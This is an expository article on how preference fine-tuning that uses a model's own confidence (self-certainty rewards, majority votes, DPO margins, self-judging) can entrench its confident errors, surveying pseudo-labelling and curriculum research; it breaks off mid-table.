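# How a Model's Own Confidence Can Entrench Its Errors in Preference Fine-Tuning

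## What counts as a model's own confidence, and where does it enter training?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers use comparisons between answers, or rewards that stand for such comparisons, to make the model produce the preferred kind of answer more often. Originally the comparisons came from people, but many current methods take some of them from the model itself, using the probabilities it assigns, how often its answers agree, or its grading of its own work. This saves labour and often improves the model, but a mistake the model already makes with high confidence can become evidence for training it to repeat that mistake.

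In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for the capital of Saskatchewan. It answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, but the capital is Regina. The model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens (word-pieces) of its answer, was 0.987. Regina was still the second-ranked candidate halfway through the network but had dropped to fourteenth near the last layer.

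*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training rule called Intuitor. It samples several answers to a question, scores each by how certain the model was while writing it, and raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. It uses no answer key. If a developer ran this rule on Canadian geography and the samples ending in Saskatoon were the more certain ones, as they probably would be at 0.987, the reward would favour Saskatoon over Regina at every update.

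### Policies, pairs and the DPO loss

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution over answers that training can reshape. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$.

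Learning from pairs requires a link between comparisons and numbers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and only the difference between rewards matters:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 4 has a 98 per cent chance.

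The older procedure fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood beforehand. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best policy under that penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

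$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z$ cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and the policy itself can play the part of the reward model. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(d_\theta - d_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

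Here $d_\theta$ is the log probability that the policy gives the chosen answer minus the one it gives the rejected answer, and $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference for the reference model. The quantity $m$ is the implicit reward margin, which measures how far the model's relative preference between two answers has moved since the start of training. Both this margin and the model's current probabilities are called the model's confidence, but they can favour different answers. Suppose the reference model gives Saskatoon 0.90 and Regina 0.05, and training on pairs with Regina as the chosen answer shifts these to 0.80 and 0.10. The margin now favours Regina, but the model still answers Saskatoon eight times as often.

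DPO's gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, which will matter when developers reweight pairs. But as Huang and colleagues point out, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, at every finite value of $m$, so training can keep widening a margin long after the ranking is right.

Reinforcement learning can also work without pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *OR Else* (2026) explains, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For example, a model might answer the Saskatchewan question eight times, giving Saskatoon six times, Regina once and Moose Jaw once. If an answer key determines the reward, Regina earns a reward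 of 1 and an advantage of +2.65, and every other answer gets an advantage of −0.38. If the most frequent answer is rewarded instead, each Saskatoon answer gets +0.58 and Regina gets −1.73. If the reward is a graded score such as certainty, at least one answer has a positive advantage unless all the scores tie, even when every answer in the group is wrong.

### Five ways to read confidence off a model

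A self-derived confidence signal is any label, weight, order or reward that a developer computes from the policy's own probabilities, samples or judgements. The common ones come from five sources.

| Source | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | $\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})$, or the average of the logarithms | How probable this exact wording was |
| Token entropy or self-certainty | $-\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert}\sum_t H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\lt t}))$ or $\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\lt t}))$ | How peaked the next-token distributions were |
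| Vote share | $p_a = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}$ | How many of $G$ samples end in answer $a$ |
| Implicit reward margin | $m$, as in the DPO loss | How far training has moved the policy towards one answer over another |
| Self-judgement | A grade drawn from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{judging prompt}, x, y)$ | What the model outputs when a prompt tells it to grade |

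Raw likelihood penalizes longer responses. Ten tokens with probability 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, and a hundred have 0.006, which is why Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such rewards, including versions that average the logarithms, and is the source of several formulas above.

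Entropy and self-certainty are calculated from the whole distribution at each step, regardless of which token came out. $H$ is the entropy, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform distribution has a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. These scores depend only on the probabilities, not on whether the answer is true. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers than entropy or perplexity.

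Vote share needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. "Majority vote" in this literature usually means the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a hard version, which gives the winning answer a reward of 1 and the rest 0, from a soft version, which rewards each answer with its share of the vote. Extra samples help only if the model already favours the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case of two possible answers, where the majority of a large enough sample is wrong if each sample is right less than half the time. If each sample has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a single sample is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a vote of nine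 73 per cent, and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent. When a model makes a confident factual error, its samples for that question tend to be right less than half the time. Huang and colleagues resampled each such error ten times, and 68.4 per cent of those in instruction-tuned models produced the same false name again.

The implicit margin has been surprisingly accurate as a probability estimate. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier measurements in which preference models with $10^8$ to $10^{10}$ parameters were right about $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$ of the time when their margin was $\rho$. This is an average over pairs, so it can hide poor calibration on particular kinds of pairs.

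When a model judges its own answers, the defects of machine judges enter its training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) lists several that earlier studies found, including a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for the judge's own writing. The last is a problem here because the judge also wrote the answers.

### Label, weight, order or reward

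How much damage a confident error can do depends on the use a developer makes of the signal.

Training is most exposed to the model's errors when the model's own confidence determines the preference label. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes work that scored two answers by the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. For questions with one final answer, majority voting also uses the model's confidence this way, by preferring the answer the model gives most often. The policy's mistake can then become a pseudo-label, which is a label the model generates and then trains on, and the loss pushes the policy towards it as strongly as towards any other label.

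*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses preference pairs ranked by GPT-4 or a separate reward model. It multiplies the loss on each pair by a power of the policy's own probability for that ranking. A policy that wrongly prefers Saskatoon cannot make it the chosen answer, but it can reduce the weight on the pair that would have corrected the error.

A confidence signal used to select or order training data does harm through the examples it leaves out. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) picks training pairs by the size of the implicit reward gap, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* uses margins to decide which pairs go to a human expert. If a developer sends experts only the pairs with small margins, the model's confident errors, which have large margins, never reach the people who would catch them.

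When the signal is the reward, as in Intuitor, the developer recomputes it for every batch from the current policy. The reward can therefore get worse as training proceeds, whereas a frozen model's label may be wrong but doesn't change. Tan and colleagues measure this dependence as policy–reward coupling, which is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used and the reward the policy alone would have given. A hard vote by a single policy has a coupling of 1. They also show that when the winning answer is wrong, the share of wrongly rewarded samples equals the vote share of the winner plus that of the true answer. In the Saskatchewan group, that is seven samples out of eight. The soft version lowers the average error from 0.875 to 0.69, which is still a poor training signal.

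Developers accept these risks mostly because of cost. Human comparisons are expensive, and checking answers automatically requires worked solutions in mathematics or test suites in programming. Tan and colleagues add that private and industrial collections have plenty of text but few labels. In the longer term, both He and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues expect models to reach tasks that people can no longer judge reliably, when outside labels will run out whatever the budget. Training on a model's own confidence also often works. In the Intuitor experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems without seeing any answers. Training with the answer key raised its score to 63.6 per cent.

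### What average calibration hides

One might hope to trust these signals whenever a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers at 80 per cent confidence turn out right 80 per cent of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size $n_b$:

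$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \big\rvert$$

Here are invented figures for a model that answers 1,000 questions about capitals.

| Group | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bin | 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Middle bin | 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0 |
| High bin | 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 0.95 | 0 |
| High bin, capital is the largest city | 0.95 | 475 | 475 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
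| High bin, capital is not the largest city | 0.95 | 25 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The calibration error is zero. A developer who keeps every answer with confidence of 0.95 or above as a pseudo-label gets 500 labels with only 25 errors, but all 25 teach the model the same false rule.

Real models show the milder form of this. Huang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B had a calibration error of only 0.018, but it still gave 38 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more, alongside 1,406 right ones. With instruction tuning, the number of these confident errors rose from 38 to 596 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the same paper's test of prompt formats found a rise from 92 to 924 for the Qwen pair, but the number rose in both cases. Missing knowledge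 is not the only cause of confident errors. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave false answers to questions they had the knowledge to answer, 9 to 43 per cent of those answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

Training a model on its own answers can increase its confident errors while its average accuracy barely changes. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 0.573 to 0.567, but accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 0.867 to 0.800. That is about eight extra errors in 120, on one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A related measure that gives most weight to the most confident answers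 fell in all three repetitions of the experiment.

Sumit and colleagues separate two properties that a single calibration figure combines. Temperature is the overall level of confidence, and a developer can correct it afterwards by rescaling the model's outputs with one number. Discrimination is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones, and rescaling cannot in general repair it. Most of the signals above depend on discrimination. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the overall level of a certainty score and leaves only the ranking and spacing of the answers.

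### A measurable definition of entrenchment

Entrenchment means that a wrong answer gains probability through training on the model's own signal and becomes harder to correct. To measure it, start with prompts that have gold labels, which come from outside the model and count as correct. Keep the prompts the model gets wrong before training, and record the wrong answer $a^-$ it gives to each. After $k$ training steps, take two readings:

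- the change in the wrong answer's probability, $\pi_k(a^- \mid x) - \pi_0(a^- \mid x)$;
- the number of gold-labelled corrections, at a fixed learning rate, before the right answer overtakes it, compared with the number the untrained model needed.

An error is entrenched if both have gone up. Probability alone can mislead near the top of the scale, where a move from 0.987 to 0.999 looks small but raises the odds from 76:1 to 999:1. Some errors are hard to correct even before any self-training. When Huang and colleagues put the correct evidence into the prompt, Mistral-7B still made about a third of its confident errors.

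The measurement also needs a comparison run with the same number of steps on gold labels, because any training shifts probabilities. Sumit and colleagues note that when a model trains on exact samples from its own policy, the expected update is zero, since $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$. Training on its own output therefore entrenches nothing unless something biases the process. In their loop, the bias came from fitting each answer twice and from excluding unlikely tokens during sampling.

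The closest template is an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. Low entropy was the only reward, and they tracked the model's most likely answer throughout. On 22 problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The experiment covers the first reading but not the second, the count of corrections.

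It also isolates each problem, which ordinary training does not. A normal batch mixes many prompts that share the same parameters, and Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in that prompt's output. A wrong label on the Saskatchewan question would therefore barely change the Saskatchewan answer. The other prompts in the batch would shift it in whichever direction their errors shared, and an experimenter cannot determine that direction by counting wrong labels.

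## What did earlier work on pseudo-labels and curricula find?

Developers trained models on the models' own labels long before language models existed, and most of the careful measurements of how this goes wrong come from image classification. These studies use semi-supervised learning, in which a few examples have gold labels and many have none. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes the basic loop, in which a developer trains a classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label some of the rest, trains a new classifier on both sets, and repeats until no unlabelled examples remain.

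### Entropy minimization and the cluster assumption

It isn't obvious why this should work, since the classifier's guesses contain no outside information. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out that a model of labels given inputs gains nothing from unlabelled inputs under ordinary maximum likelihood. Unlabelled data can help only if the developer assumes something about how inputs and labels relate. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that classes overlap little, so that a good classifier should be confident about almost every input. They chose parameters to maximize

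$$\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j \in \text{unlabelled}} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_j)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\alpha$ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. Ordinary self-training is the case $\alpha = 1$.

With two classes, if $z$ is the model's log-odds for one class and $p = \sigma(z)$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$. A step that lowers entropy therefore raises $z$ when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. The entropy term thus makes the model more confident in whichever class it already favored, whether or not that class is correct.

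The justification for pseudo-labeling is the cluster assumption that inputs of the same class bunch together, so the boundary between classes should run through regions with few inputs. This assumption can easily be false. For example, suppose a classifier must identify provincial capitals by population. If large and small cities form two groups with a gap between them, a boundary in the gap would classify Vancouver as a capital and Victoria, the actual capital of British Columbia, as an ordinary town.

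Grandvalet and Bengio tested both cases on artificial data. When the clusters matched the classes, entropy minimization had an average error of 14.1 per cent, against 14.9 per cent for the same classifier trained on the gold labels alone and 10.4 per cent for one that had every label. They then moved the true boundary to cut through the middle of each cluster. A mixture model, which fits clusters directly, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. Entropy minimization did about as well as training on gold labels alone, but only because cross-validation against those labels had set $\alpha$ close to zero. This correction depended on the gold labels, because the model's entropy could not have shown that the assumption was false.

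*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to neural networks with a very simple method. At every update, the network takes the class it finds most probable for each unlabelled example and trains on it as if it were the true label. Lee kept the weight on these labels at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then raised it slowly, because too high a weight disrupted learning even on the gold labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels reduced the error from 8.57 to 5.03 per cent with 600 gold labels, and from 21.89 to 16.15 per cent with 100. They also reduced the entropy of the network's predictions on the unlabelled digits to about a fifth of its former value.

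Lee describes pseudo-labelling as equivalent in effect to entropy minimization, and in the two-class case both move the log-odds in the same direction. With cross-entropy loss, a pseudo-label that the model already gives probability $c$ produces a gradient of size $1-c$, while a gold label that contradicts it produces an opposing gradient of size $c$. At $c = 0.95$, the gold label's gradient is nineteen times as large. A gold label can therefore correct an error at that confidence fairly easily, but most unlabelled examples never get one, so their errors must be corrected through training on other examples.

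### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how pseudo-labeling fails. It defines confirmation bias as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes it more confident in them and resistant to later change.

Arazo and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A 13-layer network first trained for 10 epochs on only the gold-labelled images. Its predicted probabilities for each unlabelled image then became that image's label for the next epoch, through 400 epochs in all. One added penalty kept the network from putting every image in the same class, and another pushed each prediction towards a single class. Arazo and colleagues call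 this version naive pseudo-labelling.

Arazo and colleagues then added two remedies. The first was mixup, an existing technique that blends random pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a wrong label rarely appears at full weight. The second was to include at least 16 gold-labelled images in every batch of 100 by repeating the ones they had. With only 500 gold labels, a random batch would contain about one, and the pseudo-labels would dominate the loss.

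| Validation error, per cent | CIFAR-10, 500 gold labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 gold labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 gold labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

The same network trained on gold labels alone had test errors of 43.64 per cent with 500 labels and 19.26 per cent with 4,000. These results are only roughly comparable with the pseudo-labelling ones, because they came from a different evaluation set and more image augmentation, but they suggest that naive pseudo-labelling made the network worse with 500 gold labels and considerably better with 4,000.

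Repeating the gold labels more often sometimes increased the error. With 500 gold labels, raising the minimum number per batch from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68 to 19.40 per cent. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. A different architecture, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error of 29.50 per cent with both remedies, because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels while failing to learn the gold ones properly. Adding random colour changes and mild dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the error to 10.94 per cent.

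Arazo and colleagues observed confirmation bias directly by tracking how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. That certainty rose dramatically during naive training, and both remedies reduced it. They measured it as the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p) + \log C$ for $C$ classes. Apart from the constant, this is the self-certainty score that Intuitor uses as a reward, so developers now train models to increase a quantity that served as a symptom of confirmation bias in 2019. Unlike Intuitor, Arazo and colleagues averaged it only over wrong predictions, which they could identify because they had the gold labels.

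Wrong pseudo-labels do much of their damage early in training. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network on a toy problem with 2, 5, 10 or 20 gold labels per class. Its final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20, but much less accurate with 2. After about 25 of the 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining errors. Wen and colleagues then mixed in labels from a separate clustering procedure for five epochs, at various points in training. These labels helped most at the start, before the network had fitted many wrong labels of its own.

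### Why confidence thresholds miss confident errors

One precaution is to train only on pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold, often 0.95. FixMatch, a widely used method, does this and also requires the network to give the same label to a distorted copy of the image. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) observes that such thresholds work in practice but that their justification is heuristic.

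Whether a threshold helps depends on how often wrong labels pass it. If the model is right on a share $a$ of examples, and a fraction $r$ of its right labels and $w$ of its wrong ones pass, the accuracy of the labels that remain is

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the labels are correct ($a = 0.8$), and the filter keeps 60 per cent of the correct labels ($r = 0.6$) and 10 per cent of the wrong ones ($w = 0.1$). Filtering then raises label accuracy from 80 to 96 per cent. If the filter also keeps 60 per cent of the wrong labels ($w = 0.6$), it discards 40 per cent of the data without improving accuracy. On a group of questions where the model is always wrong, $a = 0$, so label accuracy stays at zero whatever the threshold.

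Raising the threshold also has drawbacks. In *CoVar* (2026), stricter thresholds on an image-segmentation task gave more accurate labels but far fewer of them, and labels with confidence above 0.95 were still less accurate than their confidence implied. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) argues that uncalibrated scores increase confirmation bias, and proposes rescaling the model's outputs before filtering them by entropy. But rescaling corrects only the overall level of confidence, so the most confident errors still tend to pass the filter.

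Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, built a version of MNIST in which most digits are ambiguous. With up to 200 gold labels, more than 40 per cent of the pseudo-labels that passed FixMatch's confidence threshold were wrong. With 250, FixMatch reached 71.3 per cent accuracy, while a network trained on the gold labels alone reached 82.3. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which adjusts the threshold to how well the model has learned each class, did little better than FixMatch at 74.8. Its thresholds can account for some classes being harder to learn, but within each class it still treats the model's confidence as evidence that a pseudo-label is correct.

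Accurate pseudo-labels did not ensure an accurate model either. In another version of MNIST, near-copies of a few digits dominated each class. The pseudo-labels that passed FixMatch's confidence threshold were right more often than on ordinary MNIST, but accuracy on normal test digits levelled off lower because training kept reinforcing the same few patterns. Accuracy rose from 85.1 to 92.9 per cent when Gilhuber and colleagues chose the 250 gold-labelled digits to cover the range of the data instead of picking them at random.

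### When "easy" means "confident"

Curriculum learning tries to improve training by presenting easy examples before hard ones. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the model's current loss decide what is easy. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $v_i$ is 1 for examples in use and 0 for the rest, training solves

$$\min_{\theta,\; v_i \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_i v_i L_i(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i v_i$$

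Each example contributes $v_i(L_i - \lambda)$, so the best choice is $v_i = 1$ when $L_i < \lambda$ and $v_i = 0$ when $L_i > \lambda$. The developer raises $\lambda$ over time until every example is in use.

In Kumar and colleagues' work on self-paced learning, the target labels were always known. The method lowered the test error from 35.4 to 30.8 per cent on one of five DNA-classification tasks, where the standard algorithm tended to get stuck in a poor solution, but made little difference on the other four. Kumar and colleagues also considered calling an example easy when the model was certain about the example's hidden variables, such as the position of a car in a photograph. They decided against it, partly because "certainty does not imply correctness".

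If the label is the model's own top answer, that distinction disappears. The loss becomes $L_i = -\log c_i$, where $c_i$ is the model's confidence, and the rule $L_i < \lambda$ is the same as $c_i > e^{-\lambda}$. Self-paced learning then becomes a confidence threshold that falls over time. The table below shows the effect on three questions about capitals. Huang and colleagues measured the 0.987 confidence for Saskatoon, and the other probabilities are invented.

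| Question | Top answer and confidence | Loss on own label | Probability of true answer | Loss on gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | Saskatoon, 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| France | Paris, 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| Mongolia | Ulaanbaatar, 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.600 | 0.511 |

With gold labels, the model trains on the France example first and the Saskatchewan example last, after it has learned from all the others. If the model's own labels replace the gold ones, Saskatchewan comes first, and at $\lambda = 0.02$ it is the only training example. Whether a similar reversal happens with preference pairs depends on who ranked them.

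The model also learns little from examples that enter early in this way. *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that when the latest model relabelled the same images, the training loss started very low because the model already fitted its own labels. Distorting the images more strongly made the task hard enough to be useful again.

### What restarting removes

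Curriculum labelling (2020) also starts with the most confident pseudo-labels and adds more in each round, but it resets the network's parameters before each one. It reached 94.91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 gold labels.

Errors can pass from one round to the next through the labels or through the parameters. A network that continues training keeps what it learned from earlier wrong labels, even after those labels have changed. Resetting the parameters between rounds prevents this, but the wrong labels that the previous network produced at the end of its round remain. The reset network will learn these as readily as correct ones unless the gold labels and the other examples contradict them.

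### When self-training corrects errors

Self-training provably corrects errors under some conditions. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied a classifier that fits pseudo-labels while giving each input the same label as its slightly altered versions. Two inputs are neighbours if their altered versions can overlap. A class has expansion factor $c$ if adding the neighbours of any sufficiently small set of its examples makes that set at least $c$ times as large.

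The theorem requires that less than a third of any class has wrong pseudo-labels, that $c$ is greater than 3, and that few examples have close neighbours in another class. If $\mu$ bounds the share of examples that do, the best classifier under this training objective satisfies

$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

When $c = 6$, $\mu = 0$ and 10 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, the error falls to at most 4 per cent. Raising $\mu$ to 1 per cent raises the bound to 6.4 per cent.

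For example, suppose ten of 100 dog photographs have the pseudo-label "wolf". With an expansion factor of 6, those ten and their neighbours make up at least 60 photographs, so at least 50 of the neighbours have the right label. The classifier must give neighbours the same label, and it contradicts fewer pseudo-labels by overruling the ten wrong ones than by overruling the fifty right ones.

Now suppose the ten wrong photographs are exactly the ones with snow in them. Cropping, flipping and recolouring never remove the snow, so these photographs are neighbours only of one another and the expansion factor is 1. A classifier that calls every dog in snow a wolf fits all the pseudo-labels and is perfectly consistent, so changing it would not improve the training objective. The share of wrong labels is still 10 per cent, but no correctly labelled example is close enough to the wrong ones to correct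 them.

Co-training, which dates from 1998, dealt with this by using two classifiers with different information, such as the words on a web page and the links pointing to it. Each classifier trained on the other's most confident labels. The original theory assumed that the two kinds of information were independent given the true label, so the classifiers would not tend to make the same mistakes.

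### What language models change

An image classifier's pseudo-label is its top class from a fixed list, while a language model's is sampled text, which contains much more than the final answer. Training on that text also reinforces the reasoning that led to the answer "Saskatoon", and the model may use the same reasoning on other questions.

Altered versions of an input are also harder to use with language models. Rewording a question is the closest equivalent to cropping a photograph, but a model that confuses largest cities with capitals will probably make the same mistake in every wording, so its wrong answers will agree with each other. Restarting training also helps less. An image classifier can restart from random parameters, which contain no errors about animals, but a language model restarts from its pretrained state, which may be where the error came from. However, pretraining often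 makes a language model's early labels good, and early labels mattered most in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

The largest change is that the model being trained also produces its later training data. A wrong label does not change a photograph, so a better classifier can relabel it. In language-model training, the candidate answers come from the model, so an answer that loses probability also becomes rarer in the data. If the model answers Regina with a probability of one in eight, that answer appears at least once in about 66 per cent of groups of eight samples. At one in a hundred it appears in 8 per cent of groups, and at one in a thousand in fewer than 1 per cent. A group without Regina contains no right answer to reward, even if the developer has an answer key.

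## What happens when preference pairs are weighted or ordered by the model's agreement?

A fixed set of preference pairs avoids that last problem, because Regina appears in its pair even if the model would rarely write it. If the labels also come from people or a stronger model, the policy's mistakes cannot become labels. But many methods use the policy's confidence to decide how much weight each pair gets or when to train on it. A pair that contradicts a confident error can then have too little influence to correct it.

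### The weight built into DPO

DPO itself already weights pairs by the policy's confidence. Its loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Since $\sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))$,

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

and the gradient with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

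The bracketed term is the direction that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight in that direction. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.50 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. A pair that the policy ranks against the label by a margin of 3 therefore gets about twenty times the weight of one that it ranks with the label by the same margin.

DPO corrects few errors, although on this account it should be good at correcting them. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models of different sizes on Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. The run they describe most fully used the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the starting model gave the chosen answer the higher probability. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, just before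 the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the misranked pairs. The loss had fallen mainly because margins had grown on pairs already in the right order.

The reason is that the margin measures movement since the start of training, while the ranking depends on raw probabilities. Before the first update the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.50, however badly the model ranks it. Write $q_w$ and $q_l$ for the reference model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the current policy's. Let $c = \log(q_l/q_w)$ be the reference model's preference for the rejected answer. Then

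$$m = \beta\,\big(\log(\pi_w/\pi_l) + c\big)$$

and the chosen answer overtakes the rejected one only when $m$ reaches $\beta c$, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

This is easy for short answers. If the reference model gives Saskatoon 0.90 and Regina 0.05, $c$ is 2.9, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has to fall only from 0.69 to 0.56. But if both answers have 200 tokens and the rejected one's log probability is higher by 0.25 per token, $c$ is 50, so the margin has to reach 5 and the loss has to fall to 0.007. At a margin of 3, the pair's weight has already fallen to 0.05, although the rejected answer is still nearly 500 million times as probable under the model. Chen and colleagues did find that the pairs that were hard for DPO were much longer than the easy ones.

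### FocalPO and the pairs the model contradicts

Liu and colleagues took this result as a reason to spend less effort on misranked pairs. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by $p^g$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's own probability for the labelled ranking. With $dp/dm = p(1-p)$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-p^g\log p\big] = -\,p^g\,(1-p)\,(1 + g\log p)$$

so the weight on a pair changes from $1-p$ to $p^g(1-p)(1+g\log p)$. The published experiments use $g = 0.05$. The last column of the table shows what a much larger exponent would do.

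| Margin | DPO | FocalPO, $g = 0.05$ | Same formula, $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
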